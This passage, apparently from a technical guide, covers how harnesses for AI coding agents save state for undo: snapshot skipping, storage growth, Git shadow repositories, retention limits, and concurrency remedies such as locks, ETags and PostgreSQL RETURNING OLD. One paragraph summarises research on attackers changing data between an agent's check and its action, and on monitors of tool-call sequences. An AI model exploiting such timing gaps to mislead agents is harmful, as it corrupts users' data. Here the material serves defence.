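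Such a list can be wrong, for instance if it treats `find -delete` as a harmless search. DeltaBox guards against this by recording changed files even after a supposedly read-only action, and skips only the copy of the process's memory. Yan's sandbox also has a list of safe commands, but it runs them without copying the workspace, so a mistake in that list would leave nothing to restore from.

DeltaBox's rule for skipping read-only steps is off by default because it makes restoring slower. To return to a skipped step, DeltaBox restores the last full snapshot before it and reruns the read-only commands to bring the process's memory back to the same point. Dong and colleagues recommend the option only when memory for snapshots is scarcer than time for restores. A system that saves only files could skip read-only steps without slowing restores, because those steps don't change the files.

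Crab checks what a command did rather than its text, which often gives too little information. In Wu and colleagues' terminal tests, 60 percent of the tool calls were shell commands, and only about 5 percent of those contained an output redirect, one of the few visible signs of a write.

Crab therefore uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to record which files each step creates, writes, renames or deletes. It also checks whether processes have started or ended and whether those still running have changed their memory. It ignores helper processes that have finished. If only files have changed, it saves only files. The check usually takes 30 to 75 milliseconds and runs while the model is generating.

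With this method, Crab skipped the snapshot for 87 percent of Claude Code's steps, and for 75 and 70 percent of steps by two other coding agents, SWE-agent and iFlow-cli. To check these decisions, Wu and colleagues labelled 2,063 of iFlow-cli's steps by hand. Crab caught all 575 steps that changed files and all 99 that changed processes. It also flagged 34 steps that had left the files unchanged, for instance because a command wrote something to a file and then removed it. Each of these led to one needless snapshot of the files, which takes tens of milliseconds. In the tests with one crash per task, runs with Crab took at most 1.9 percent longer than runs without snapshots or crashes.

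Crab also saves no state for a step that changes only a remote database, so a harness that relies on Crab still needs something like Planarian's proxy to save the old rows.

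## How fast does the saved state grow?

The storage that before-images take up depends on three quantities:

stored volume = bytes saved per write × writes per day × days kept

If the shop's agent changes 1,000 product records a day, and the harness saves 2 kilobytes for each and keeps each copy for 30 days, the saved state levels off at 60 megabytes. From then on, the harness deletes as much each day as it adds. If it never deletes anything, the saved state keeps growing for as long as the agent works.

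The number of bytes saved per write can vary enormously. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits to a 4 GB file, such as a disk image, and each edit replaces 4 KiB. The edits replace 400 KiB in total, but a harness that copies the whole file before each edit stores 400 GB, about a million times as much. If the agent does this every day and the harness keeps each copy for a week, the copies fill 2.8 TB.

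The gap is much smaller when the whole state is small. *EvoUndo* (2026), a study of agents that modify their own harness, compared the two approaches on 300 tasks. A full snapshot of the harness's state took 1,165 bytes, and the old values of only the parts that changed took 178 bytes on average, so disk space isn't a concern with either approach.

Project folders are large enough for the choice to matter. *RippleCP* (2026), which measures when checkpoints are worth taking, saved each checkpoint of a coding agent's workspace as a compressed archive. The archives averaged 13.94 MB, even without the project's Git history, installed Python libraries and build folders. At 100 checkpoints a day, such archives would fill almost 10 GB in a week, although most files would be identical from one archive to the next.

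### How a shadow repository stores files

A shadow repository stores identical files only once. When the harness takes a snapshot, Git does the following:

1. It computes a hash of each new or changed file, a short code that in practice differs whenever the content differs.
2. If the repository already holds an object with that hash, Git stores nothing. Otherwise it compresses the whole file and stores it under the hash.
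3. For each folder, it stores a list of names and hashes, called a tree. The hash of the top folder's tree identifies the snapshot.

If an agent edits one file in a project of 5,000, the next snapshot adds one file and a new tree for each folder above it. The other 4,999 files take no extra space. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot like this after every step. The system keeps its repository outside the workspace and uses only low-level Git commands that write to the repository without touching the agent's files.

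At first, Git stores even a slightly changed file in full. The online Git handbook shows this with a source file of about 22 kilobytes. After one short line is added, Git stores a second complete copy, and each copy takes about 7 kilobytes compressed. Later, Git packs its objects together and stores similar files as differences, or deltas. In the example, it keeps the newest version whole and reduces the older one to a delta of 9 bytes.

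This saves a lot of space over a long history of text files. According to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.54.0?* (2026), the repository for Git's source code would take 7.46 GiB if every object were uncompressed, but it takes 181 MiB on disk. The largest file version in the repository is about 1 MB.

The 4 GB file gets no such saving because, according to the Git manual, Git by default compresses files over 512 MiB but does not store them as deltas. If the file holds video or other data that is already compressed, 100 edits will still take about 400 GB. Git 2.54 lets developers plug in other storage formats, and GitLab's example of what they could build is a better format for large binary files.

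Delta compression can also save little space on smaller binary files. In a compressed archive, a small change to the contents can alter most of the bytes that follow, so the old and new versions have little in common. A build may rewrite hundreds of generated files at every step. Installed libraries change less often, but Git must read, hash and compress all of them for the first snapshot and again whenever an update replaces them.

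Git also creates deltas only when it packs objects, so a busy session can fill the disk before Git has compressed anything against an earlier version. Some tools may miss part of the space savings. In the handbook's example, packing left out two objects that no commit referred to. The coding agents Docker Agent and Kilo Code store trees without commits, according to Docker's *Snapshots* and Kilo Code's *Checkpoints*. Whether their snapshots ever get deltas may depend on Git's version and settings.

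### Cutting files into chunks

Backup programs cut large files into chunks and store each distinct chunk once. The simplest method uses chunks of a fixed size. This works well when an edit overwrites bytes in place, but inserting a single byte at the start of a file shifts all the later bytes by one, so none of the new chunks match the old ones.

*A Thorough Investigation of Content-Defined Chunking Algorithms for Data Deduplication* (2024) compares methods that avoid this by choosing the cuts from the content. The backup program restic uses one of them, which restic's *Foundation* (2015) explains. In outline:

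1. restic slides a window of 64 bytes along the file and computes a fingerprint of the bytes inside it at each position. It can update the fingerprint from the previous one, so this is fast.
2. It makes a cut wherever the fingerprint fits a fixed pattern. If the pattern were "the last 20 bits are zero", random data would fit it about once every 2²⁰ bytes, or once per mebibyte.
3. It hashes each chunk and stores those that are new.

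Once the window moves past an inserted byte, it contains the same 64 bytes as before, so restic makes the later cuts in the same places. Usually only the chunk with the insertion changes. rustic's *Backups and Deduplication* gives restic's chunk size as 512 KiB to 8 MiB, with a target average of 1 MiB.

The next table applies these methods to the 4 GB file, assuming that the 100 edits are scattered and overwrite bytes in place.

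| What the tool stores | Space for 100 edits |
|---|---|
| The whole file before every edit | 400 GB |
| Fixed blocks of 4 MiB | 4 GB once, then about 400 MB |
| Content-defined chunks of about 1 MiB | 4 GB once, then somewhat over 100 MB |
| Only the bytes that each edit replaces | 400 KiB |

Chunks are still much larger than the edits. In *pve-zsync + borgbackup "changed size" discrepancy*, a discussion on the mailing list of the backup program Borg, a user had switched to unusually small chunks and still needed 7.98 MB to store a change, while a tool that compares two files directly needed 0.158 MB. Someone replied that a 100 MB file makes about 50 chunks at Borg's default setting, so 50 one-byte changes, one in each chunk, would force Borg to store the whole file again. With 500 chunks, Borg could reuse 90 percent of the file but would need ten times as much memory to keep track of it.

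The memory needed for the chunk index can become the limit. In a test described in BorgBackup's *create_chunker-params.txt*, chunks a sixteenth of the size made the index 16 times as large. For 37 terabytes of similar data, the index would need about 42 GB of memory with the smaller chunks and 2.6 GB with the larger ones.

For disk images, BorgBackup recommends fixed blocks, because data inside an image stays at the same position, so choosing block boundaries by content gains little. For source code, restic's method would save no space within files smaller than 512 KiB, because it doesn't split them. Git's deltas suit those files better.

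Chunking also saves much less time than space. To find the one chunk that changed, the program has to read the whole 4 GB file again. On a disk that reads 1 GB a second, that takes 4 seconds per edit, and 100 edits require reading 400 GB. A filesystem that shares unchanged blocks avoids the rereading because it handles each write itself and tracks which blocks changed.

### Stores that filled the disk

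Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had no disk limit on its snapshots in early 2026. On March 11, a user, de Leeuw van Weenen (2026), reported that it kept creating files of about 1 GB, even with no project open. A member of Cursor's staff confirmed the lack of a limit within minutes and suggested deleting the folder, but Cursor filled it again at once.

Other users gave figures in the thread *pack eating up disk space*. One found 122 GB of snapshot files for a single project after about three days. Another saw the folder pass 300 GB within minutes, and a third measured growth of almost 1 GB a second. Edits can't explain growth that fast, and several users saw it without giving the agent any work. In such a case, the middle term of the formula is the number of snapshots the program takes, because a fault can make it take far more snapshots than there are writes.

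Cursor's staff later announced in the same thread that an update had added a disk limit. In August 2026, however, a user of version 3.16.29 reported in *Codebase snapshot staging packs leak to disk on canceled push* that the snapshot folder had reached about 15 GiB. With seven windows open, Cursor was packing the same folders separately for different windows, and it left the packs behind when a restart interrupted it. The user traced these packs to a process that uploads copies of code to Cursor's servers. They are probably not the copies used for undo, so the spring limit may work as intended but not cover them.

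Hermes's first design had a similar fault. Each project had its own shadow repository, so two projects with the same files stored them twice, and the cleanup routine did nothing. Nous Research acknowledges that the store would grow without bound. The second version, which is off by default, keeps all projects in one repository and stores identical files only once. It also runs the slow part of cleanup in the background, because reclaiming space in a large store can take tens of seconds.

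A large store can also slow the agent down. In *Very slow session due to 98GB of git snapshots*, kanaka describes asking OpenCode, another coding agent, for two fairly small changes to a Go program. The session had been running for two and a half hours, with gaps of five to eight minutes between requests to the model. The project was not especially big, but its build had downloaded about 1 GB of libraries. After kanaka turned snapshots off, deleted the stored ones and restarted the session, the task took less than a minute.

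Cleanup was also part of the problem in OpenCode. In January 2026, ariane-emory (2026) proposed a fix, explaining that OpenCode deleted individual old objects but left the folders of expired snapshots in place. The proposal, which would also have let users choose how many days to keep snapshots, closed without being merged. An independent tool, described in snapguard's *Interactive snapshot/cache guard for opencode and Cursor*, now lets users cap the snapshot folders of both OpenCode and Cursor.

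### What the limits leave out

Most tools now keep their stores small by skipping some files and deleting old copies. Besides the agents above, the table includes Kiro, whose rules come from Kiro's *Checkpointing*, and deepseek-tui, whose limits are in its source code.

| Tool | What it skips | When it deletes copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Files over 10 MB, directories with more than 50,000 files, listed folders such as `node_modules` | Above 20 checkpoints per project or 500 MB in total, or after 7 days without use of the project |
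| Docker Agent | New files over 2 MiB, files that Git ignores | Cleanup of old, unreferenced objects when a session ends |
| Kilo Code | Files that Git ignores | Hourly cleanup of objects older than 7 days |
| Kiro | Files outside the working directory | When the session ends |
| deepseek-tui | Everything, if the workspace holds more than 2 GB | Above 500 MB in total, down to 400 MB |

Hermes skips the 4 GB file, so the 100 edits take no space and the user can't undo any of them. Docker Agent skips the file if it is new to the project. Kilo Code has no documented size limit and may try to store all 100 versions. Unless the file is in an excluded folder, it makes the workspace too large for deepseek-tui, which then turns off snapshots for every file.

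A file's size is a poor guide to how serious its loss would be. Source code is small, and the user's own Git repository usually holds a recent copy. A folder of compiled programs is large, but the user can rebuild it. Losing a hand-labelled dataset, a local database or a model that took a week to train would be more serious. Developers often tell Git to ignore these large files, in which case neither the user's repository nor the shadow repository has a copy. The same is true of `.env`, a small file that often holds passwords and local settings.

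OpenCode's *Snapshots* page documents that OpenCode now saves files that Git already tracks, and untracked files up to 2 MiB each. It leaves out ignored files and anything outside the active directory. A user who hasn't read the page may see an undo command and assume it covers the whole project.

The tool therefore needs to report which files it skipped, preferably before the agent writes to them. Hermes does part of this by labelling a checkpoint that lacks the contents of a nested Git repository. Kilo Code shows a warning if it had no checkpoint to restore, but by then the old content is gone. A harness that tracks skipped files could ask the user before letting the agent overwrite one.

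The harness itself also needs the list of skipped files. To go back to a snapshot, a tool normally deletes files that the snapshot doesn't contain, since the agent presumably created them later. A large dataset that the tool skipped is also missing from the snapshot, so the undo will delete it if the tool treats it as a new file.

A change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described in *codex-git* (2025), made its snapshots skip oversized untracked files but record which ones they were. The undo then left those files alone and still removed new temporary ones. *AgentRewind* compares only the paths it tracks, so it also never deletes a file that its snapshots exclude.

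### How long to keep the copies

A before-image is useful only if it still exists when somebody notices the damage. Customers may complain about a wrong price within hours, but if an agent empties a column that the shop uses only for its annual accounts, it may be months before anyone notices. The retention period, which is how long the harness keeps the copies, has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the damage.

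The storage needed to keep saved state for longer depends on what the harness saves. At 100 checkpoints a day, 90 days of archives like those in *RippleCP* would take 125 GB. The 1,000 product records a day from the start of this section would take 730 MB for a year. A harness could sensibly delete its workspace snapshots after a week or two and keep the database before-images much longer.

A limit on size or number also shortens the retention period, often without the user noticing:

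days kept = the smallest of (time limit, size limit ÷ bytes added per day, checkpoint limit ÷ checkpoints per day)

In Hermes, the limit of 20 checkpoints determines how far back a project in daily use can be restored, because the seven-day limit counts from the last time the agent worked on the project. If the agent changes files in ten turns a day, the oldest checkpoint is two days old. On a busy day with 40 such turns, a mistake from the morning may be unrecoverable by the evening. The 500 MB limit can shorten the history further. When the checkpoints exceed it, Hermes drops the oldest ones from each project in turn, but keeps at least one per project.

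Kiro has the shortest retention period in the table, deleting all saved state when the session ends. This keeps the store small and is enough for a user who checks the agent's work straight away, but it doesn't help with a mistake found the next morning.

Seven days is a common cleanup setting for shadow repositories, and OpenDev also uses it, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*. In Kilo Code, the cleanup may remove a snapshot that a saved session still refers to. If a user tries to revert a two-week-old conversation, Kilo Code can rewind the messages but may no longer have the old files.

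A harness can cover a longer period in less space by deleting some of its older snapshots, as backup programs often do. It might keep every snapshot from today, but only one per day from the past month. Each snapshot is complete, so deleting some doesn't break the others. Restoring a daily snapshot might lose the user up to a day of good work, but that is better than having no copy from before the damage.

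Deleting single before-images takes more care. Suppose a price goes from 40 to 35 on Monday and from 35 to 30 on Tuesday. The log then holds 40 and 35. If the harness deletes the older entry, the user can return to 35 but not to 40. If the user will only ever need to return to the start of a given day, the harness can keep the oldest value of each item from that day and discard the later ones.

### Copies of deleted data

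The longer the harness retains saved state, the longer it also keeps data that somebody meant to delete. If an agent removes a password from a settings file, the before-image still contains the password. If a customer asks the shop to erase their record and the shop has an agent do it, the harness first copies the record.

OpenCode's documentation warns that snapshots can hold the full contents of files and that undoing a change "is not secure erasure". Turning snapshots off stops new copies but leaves the old ones on disk. An earlier version of the page also warned users not to treat snapshots as "secret-free metadata".

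Saved copies may outlast their retention period. Kilo Code's hourly cleanup runs only while its snapshot service is active for the project, so copies from an abandoned project can stay on disk well beyond seven days. Hermes moved its first version's repositories into an archive folder, which its automatic cleanup also deletes after the retention period. If a user has turned that cleanup off, the old copies stay until the user removes them.

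Leaving out ignored files such as `.env` keeps many passwords out of the store, but the user then can't restore those files. A harness could instead encrypt its saved copies of these files and delete those copies sooner than the rest.

Deleting one item early is harder when snapshots share their contents. A file that stayed the same for a month may belong to hundreds of snapshots, and Git keeps its content as long as any of them refers to it. The harness would have to remove the file from every snapshot and then run a cleanup that deletes the content immediately. For a leaked password, it is safer to change the password so that the saved copies no longer give access. A customer's address can't be replaced this way, so the harness has to be able to find and delete every saved copy.

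## What if the state changes between the capture and the write?

Suppose an agent is about to set a product's price to 35 while a colleague of the user edits the same product:

| Time | Event | Price in the database | Saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The harness reads the price and saves it | 40 | 40 |
| 10:00:02 | The colleague raises the price | 45 | 40 |
| 10:00:03 | The agent's write takes effect | 35 | 40 |
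| 10:20:00 | The user undoes the agent's change | 40 | 40 |

The undo runs without an error but leaves the wrong price. The product would cost 45 without the agent, but the undo log doesn't contain that price.

The agent overwrote a price it had never seen, which database engineers call a lost update. The harness also saved the wrong before-image, because the value it saved was not the value the write replaced. Either fault can occur alone. If the harness had read the price again just before the write, it would have saved 45 and the undo would have worked, but the agent would still have overwritten the colleague's change based on an outdated price. If the user had asked for a price of 35 regardless of the current price, overwriting 45 would have been correct, and only the saved 40 would have been wrong.

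### How long the capture window stays open

The capture window is the time between reading the old value and the write taking effect. If other people and programs change an item at random, at an average rate of λ, the chance that at least one change falls in a window of length w is

chance of a false before-image = 1 − e^(−λw)

If somebody changes a price once an hour on average, a window of 5 milliseconds between the capture and the write makes about one before-image in 700,000 false. The rate rises to one in 1,200 with a window of 3 seconds and to 15 percent with ten minutes. The true figures are probably higher, because real edits tend to cluster when people and agents work on the same items at the same time, as they often do.

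The length of the window depends mostly on the harness. Hermes saves a project directory at most once per conversation turn, so a file that the agent overwrites ten minutes into a turn has a ten-minute window. In the earlier example, reading 200 records in bulk before changing them one by one leaves a window of up to two minutes. Reusing the agent's own read as the before-image saves a request, but the window then includes at least one call to the model.

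In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured how much time passes between an agent's related tool calls. They treat this gap as a security problem, because an attacker who changes a file or record during it can make the agent act on a state it has not checked. They started with 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tools, and removed those that test a different kind of attack or have fewer than two tool calls. They labelled the remaining 66 by hand and found that in 56, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read.

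They then tried three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of tool calls.** GPT-4o labelled risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor stopped the agent when it was about to complete such a pair. The monitor caught 25 percent of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14 percent in the agent's own plans.
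- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the second call follows without the model in between. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three together, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent. Those figures seem inconsistent with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, unless the combined test counted only what the monitor flagged. If the monitor caught 14 percent of the 55 plans, it would flag about 8 of the 66 tasks, or 12 percent. The timing result is more useful for undo. The model accounted for most of the gap, so a harness that captures and writes in one step, without returning to the model, removes most of the window. But another program can still change the record in the remaining 0.07 seconds, because fusing the tools doesn't lock anything in the service.

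### Which remedy cures which fault

Closing the window completely takes help from the store that holds the data. The main remedies give different guarantees.

| Remedy | Prevents the lost update? | Guarantees a true before-image? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock from the agent's first read to its write | Yes | Yes |
| Lock only around the capture and the write | No | Yes |
| Write only if the version the agent read is still current | Yes | Yes, if the saved copy is of that version |
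| Write that returns the value it replaced | No | Yes |

### Locks

A lock prevents other writers from changing an item until its holder releases it. To get a true before-image, the harness needs the lock only while it saves the old price and writes the new one, which takes milliseconds. In PostgreSQL, it can open a transaction, read the row with SELECT ... FOR UPDATE, save the result, update the row and commit. The colleague's change to 45 then happens either before the read, in which case the harness saves 45, or after the commit.

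To prevent a lost update, the lock has to last from the moment the agent reads the price until it writes, including the time the model spends deciding. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a system that controls when agents' changes become final, points out that locks on single calls don't cover the planning time, because the agent locks the order while reading it, releases it, plans, then locks it again to write. The paper tests this with four agents working on the same retail order, some to cancel it and others to change its address. It defines a conflict as an agent committing a change based on a state that another agent had since altered.

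| Method | Conflicts per run | Wait, same order | Wait, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock on each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| Check before commit that nothing has changed | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Locking each call was almost as bad as not locking at all. A lock for the whole workflow worked, but agents had to wait even when they were working on different orders. When Mohammadi and colleagues replaced the artificial planning pause in these runs with a real call to GPT-4o-mini, the lock held up every other agent for the whole call, about 700 milliseconds. A larger model that takes half a minute per call would make this lock impractical.

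Checking before the commit avoided the wait by rejecting outdated writes. In the runs with a real model, the check rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Each agent whose write was rejected had to start again or give up.

Atomix records which items each agent's transaction reads and changes. When the agent finishes that phase of its work, Atomix closes the list and holds the commit until all earlier work on the same items has ended. If something the agent read has changed by then, Atomix aborts the transaction and retries it. Agents working on other items don't have to wait. However, Atomix tracks only calls that pass through its own adapters, so it misses a colleague's edit to the price on an administration page. The adapters must also list the affected items correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the lists too narrow, 66 of 200 violations got through.

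An ordinary database transaction doesn't cover the agent's planning either. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, note that an agent may reason for seconds before it submits an operation, and that the database orders only the submitted operations. A transaction can therefore be correct by the database's rules even if the prices, approvals or policies the agent relied on are out of date. Their system records everything the agent was shown and, in its strict mode, commits only if all of it still holds. The check added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to a commit, far less than a model call takes, but it requires every source of information to take part.

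### Conditional writes

With a conditional write, the harness doesn't keep anyone waiting. It tells the store to make the change only if a stated condition still holds. On the web, the condition is usually a version token called an ETag, which the server sends along with an item. For the price change, the exchange goes like this:

1. The harness requests the product. The reply contains the price, 40, and the ETag "v17". The harness saves both.
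2. The colleague raises the price to 45, and the server changes the ETag to "v18".
3. The harness sends the new price of 35 with the header `If-Match: "v17"`.
4. The server compares the tags, finds that they differ, and replies with status 412, "Precondition Failed". The price stays at 45.

The harness can now read the product again. If the user wants the price to be 35 whatever the current price is, the harness can save 45 as the old price and retry at once with "v18". If the agent chose 35 because the price was 40, the model has to decide again.

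Fielding, who edited an earlier HTTP standard on conditional requests, says one of their purposes is to prevent lost updates. Conditional requests also guarantee a true before-image, provided that the price and the tag came from the same reply and every change to the item also changes the tag. If the server then accepts the write, the item hasn't changed since the capture, so the saved price is the one the write replaced.

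That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026), a proposal for how web services could protect data that several clients edit, requires the server to compare the tags and make the change as one indivisible step. The rule must cover background jobs, scheduled tasks and administrators' tools as well as web requests. If a nightly import changes prices without changing their tags, the server will accept the agent's outdated "v17" and the before-image will be false. Under the proposal, a tag from one address isn't valid for another, even if both show the same product. The server must also reject any update sent without a condition, returning status 428, so a client can't skip the check by accident.

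Many services don't check `If-Match`. The current HTTP standard says that a server "MUST" evaluate the header, but Thomson (2025) explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that this applies only to servers whose developers choose to support it, and that most don't plan to. A server that ignores the header makes the change and reports success, so the harness can't tell whether the check passed or never ran. Before relying on `If-Match`, a developer can send a write with a deliberately wrong tag to a test record and see whether the server refuses it.

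Other stores have similar mechanisms. Kubernetes gives every object a `resourceVersion` and refuses an update that carries an old one. In DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, an update can include a condition on any of the item's fields, such as "only if the price is still 40". According to AWS's *UpdateItem*, DynamoDB can return the current item when it refuses the update, so the harness gets the new price, 45, without another read.

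A condition on the price itself can avoid needless rejections that a version token would cause. If the colleague corrects a typing error in the product's description, the version changes but the price doesn't, so a version check rejects the write. A price check allows it, and the saved price of 40 is still right. The same is true if somebody raises the price to 45 and then lowers it to 40 again. But if the harness saved the whole row, a restore would also bring back the typing error, so the condition has to cover everything the harness saves and intends to restore.

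### A test of the checks with deliberate races

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a version check refuses a write that would have been fine. It used sixteen operations from running computer systems, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file, granting someone a role and promoting a data snapshot (marking it as the one to use). Each operation has a written contract, called a predicate, that lists the conditions that must hold when the write happens. For a promotion, the snapshot must have passed validation and not already have been promoted, policy must allow the promotion, and the data must be intact.

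For each operation, Zheng and colleagues built pairs of races. In every case the agent has seen a validated snapshot at version 17, and another program makes a change before the agent's write:

- In a dangerous race, the snapshot fails a new validation and moves to version 18.
- In its harmless partner, an audit field changes, which also moves the snapshot to version 18.
- In some harmless races, the other program only writes a note to a separate table, and the snapshot stays at version 17.

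The operations ran on PostgreSQL, and the other program was timed to act exactly between the check and the write wherever a method left a gap there. A separate program used the database's log to determine whether each write was safe. Each method went through 3,520 trials.

| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless races blocked | Median time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
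| Write without a check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms | 0.30 ms |
| Read, check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Refuse if anything in the database changed | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms | 0.26 ms |
| Refuse if the item's version changed | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms | 0.20 ms |
| Refuse if the predicate no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms | 0.30 ms |
| Row lock (FOR UPDATE) | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms | 1.12 ms |
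| SERIALIZABLE transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms | 1.11 ms |

Five of the eleven situations in the test, or 45.5 percent, were dangerous races, so reading and checking before a separate write failed in every dangerous race, exactly as often as not checking. This is a worst case, because the other program always made its change between the check and the write. Zheng and colleagues also ran tests in which up to sixteen programs made changes at random moments, each about 20 times a second. In one of the busiest settings, 66 percent of attempted writes without a check were unsafe. With a separate read and check just before the write, at most 0.2 percent were unsafe in any setting. For a shop where prices change a few times a day, the remaining risk would be tiny but not zero.

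The latencies come from a database on the same machine as the test program. A single trip over a network would take many times longer than any of these checks.

The version check was safe but blocked 80 percent of the harmless races. In practice, how often it blocks a write unnecessarily depends on how often other programs make harmless changes. In the busiest random-timing test, where 70 percent of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed 78 percent of their attempts with the predicate check and 34 percent with the version check.

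A predicate check catches only the hazards its author thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested five held-out hazards that the contracts didn't mention, such as an approval that had expired since the agent's read, or a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. The predicate check missed all five in every trial. The version check caught the three that changed the item's own row. It missed the new reference and a used-up quota because those changes were in other tables.

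The researchers then tried to repair the contract for deleting files. Adding "and no references exist" to the delete statement worked if the reference was already in the database, but not if another transaction was adding it at the same time. In that case, the deletion was safe in all 100 trials only when the program deleting the file and the program adding the reference both had to lock the file's row first. Locking raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds on a separate installation. It also required changing the program that adds references, and an agent's developer often has no control over such programs.

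#### Version numbers copied by the model

The version check also depends on where the version number comes from. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Each proposal included the version the model expected. When the database compared that number with the current version, 4.9 percent of the proposals led to unsafe writes. When the harness instead supplied the number it had recorded during the read, none led to unsafe writes.

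The failures happened when models copied the version number incorrectly. If a model is given version 17 but puts 18 in its proposal, and a dangerous change happens to move the item to version 18, the check passes. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7 percent of its proposals, and 14.7 percent of its proposals led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied far more reliably and stayed at or below 1.1 percent. Larger models would probably do better still, but the harness already has the number and can add it to the request itself, so there is no reason to rely on the model to copy it.

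#### What to tell the agent after a refusal

An agent may retry a refused write. In another experiment on dangerous races, where every retry was wrong, four small models retried 48.2 percent of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and got a reading from a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 26.6 percent of the time when the message included the current state, and 1.6 percent when it instead named the failed condition and the value the database had found. A harness that refuses a write should therefore return the current value and the reason, and save a new before-image if the agent does go ahead.

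### Saving the old value in the same statement

The predicate check can allow a write after the saved state has gone out of date, so an undo could restore the wrong values. Zheng and colleagues' test doesn't measure this. Suppose the agent may set the price to 35 only while the product is on sale. The harness saves 40, the colleague raises the price to 45, and the product is still on sale. The check rightly allows the write, but an undo would restore 40 instead of 45. In the snapshot example, if the harness saved the whole row at version 17 and a harmless audit update came before the permitted promotion, restoring that row would erase the audit update.

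A version check prevents this by rejecting the write if the state has changed since the capture. The harness can then capture the state again and retry without calling the model, as long as the predicate still holds. It may have to retry several times on an item that changes often. Capturing the old value as part of the write is simpler.

Even when the capture and the write are in one transaction, the state can change between them. In PostgreSQL's default mode, READ COMMITTED, each statement sees whatever others have committed by the time it starts. A transaction can read 40, the colleague can commit 45, and the transaction's next statement will replace the 45. A proxy that saves the rows in one statement and updates them in the next, as Planarian's does, therefore needs a row lock or a stricter mode. In SERIALIZABLE mode, PostgreSQL cancels a transaction when such a conflict occurs, and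 the program has to run it again. Zheng and colleagues' program had to do this in every trial where the row changed.

Some databases can return the old value in their reply to the write. In DynamoDB, setting the update request's `ReturnValues` option to ALL_OLD returns the whole item as it was before the update, while UPDATED_OLD returns only the old values of the fields that changed. This uses no read capacity. A request that replaces a whole item can also return the old one, according to AWS's *returnValues*. In the example, the agent writes 35 and the reply contains 45, so the undo log is right even though nobody knew about the 45 beforehand. The default is NONE, so the harness has to request the old value each time.

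This method doesn't prevent the lost update unless the request also has a condition. Otherwise, the agent still overwrites 45 without having seen it, but the harness can detect this at once by comparing the returned 45 with the 40 that the agent read.

It also reverses the safe order of saving first and writing second, so a crash or a lost reply just after the change loses the old value. If the reply is lost and the harness sends the same update again, the second reply gives the old price as 35, which the agent itself wrote. To prevent this, the harness can save a provisional copy first, then make the update conditional on the version it read and raise the version in the same request. The repeated update then fails. If each change also stores an identifier chosen by the harness, the returned item shows whether the first attempt went through.

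PostgreSQL's RETURNING clause avoids the problem if the harness stores the old price before it commits. The statement has to request `old.price`, a form that PostgreSQL's *Release 18* (2025) introduced, because a plain `price` returns the new value, as PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* explains. The predicate and the capture then fit in one statement:

`UPDATE products SET price = 35 WHERE id = 7 AND on_sale RETURNING old.price;`

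A longer form of the statement can insert the returned price into an undo table, so the old and new prices commit together without a round trip to the harness.

#### When the returned value was wrong

For most of its first year, this feature could itself return a false before-image. Boberg (2026), in *BUG #19536*, showed how with two sessions and a row containing the number 7:

1. Session 1 adds 10 but doesn't commit yet.
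2. Session 2 adds 1 to the same row and requests the old value. It has to wait for session 1.
3. Session 1 commits, so the row now contains 17.
4. Session 2 continues and changes the row to 18. It reports an old value of 7.

The stored result was right, but an undo that relied on the reported value would have put back 7 and erased session 1's change. The error occurred only if the table had a trigger that runs before each update. Boberg's trigger did nothing, but real tables often have one for a practical purpose, such as filling in a "last modified" date.

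Rasheed (2026) explains in *Fix RETURNING OLD with BEFORE UPDATE trigger and concurrent update* that the error occurred because the trigger code waited for session 1 and fetched the new row, but the code that computes the old values kept using the row from before the wait. PostgreSQL released the fix in version 18.6 on August 13, 2026. The *Release Notes* (PostgreSQL, 2026) for that version list a second error in the same feature, in which the database returned the new price instead of the old one if the statement used parentheses, as in `(old).price`. Anyone with an undo log built on this feature should upgrade, and should treat entries from versions 18.0 to 18.4 with caution if the table had a `BEFORE UPDATE` trigger or the statement used parentheses in this way.

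### Ordinary files

A file has no version token that the system checks on every write, and Linux can't return a file's old content when a program overwrites it. File locks are usually advisory, so they affect only programs that request them. If the harness locks a price list and the colleague's text editor doesn't check for locks, the editor can still save over the file. Advisory locks work well between agents that share a harness but poorly between an agent and a person.

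Many tools compare hashes instead. The harness hashes the file when the agent reads it and again just before the write, and refuses the write if the hashes differ. This catches any edit the colleague made while the model was running, which accounts for most of the risk. But the harness still reads, checks and writes in separate steps, like the second method in Zheng and colleagues' table, so it misses any edit made between the last check and the write.

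Linux can close that gap by swapping two files. The Linux manual's *rename(2)* describes an option called RENAME_EXCHANGE, which exchanges the names of two files in one indivisible step. To change `prices.csv`, the harness would proceed as follows:

1. It writes the complete new version to a temporary file next to the original and flushes it to disk.
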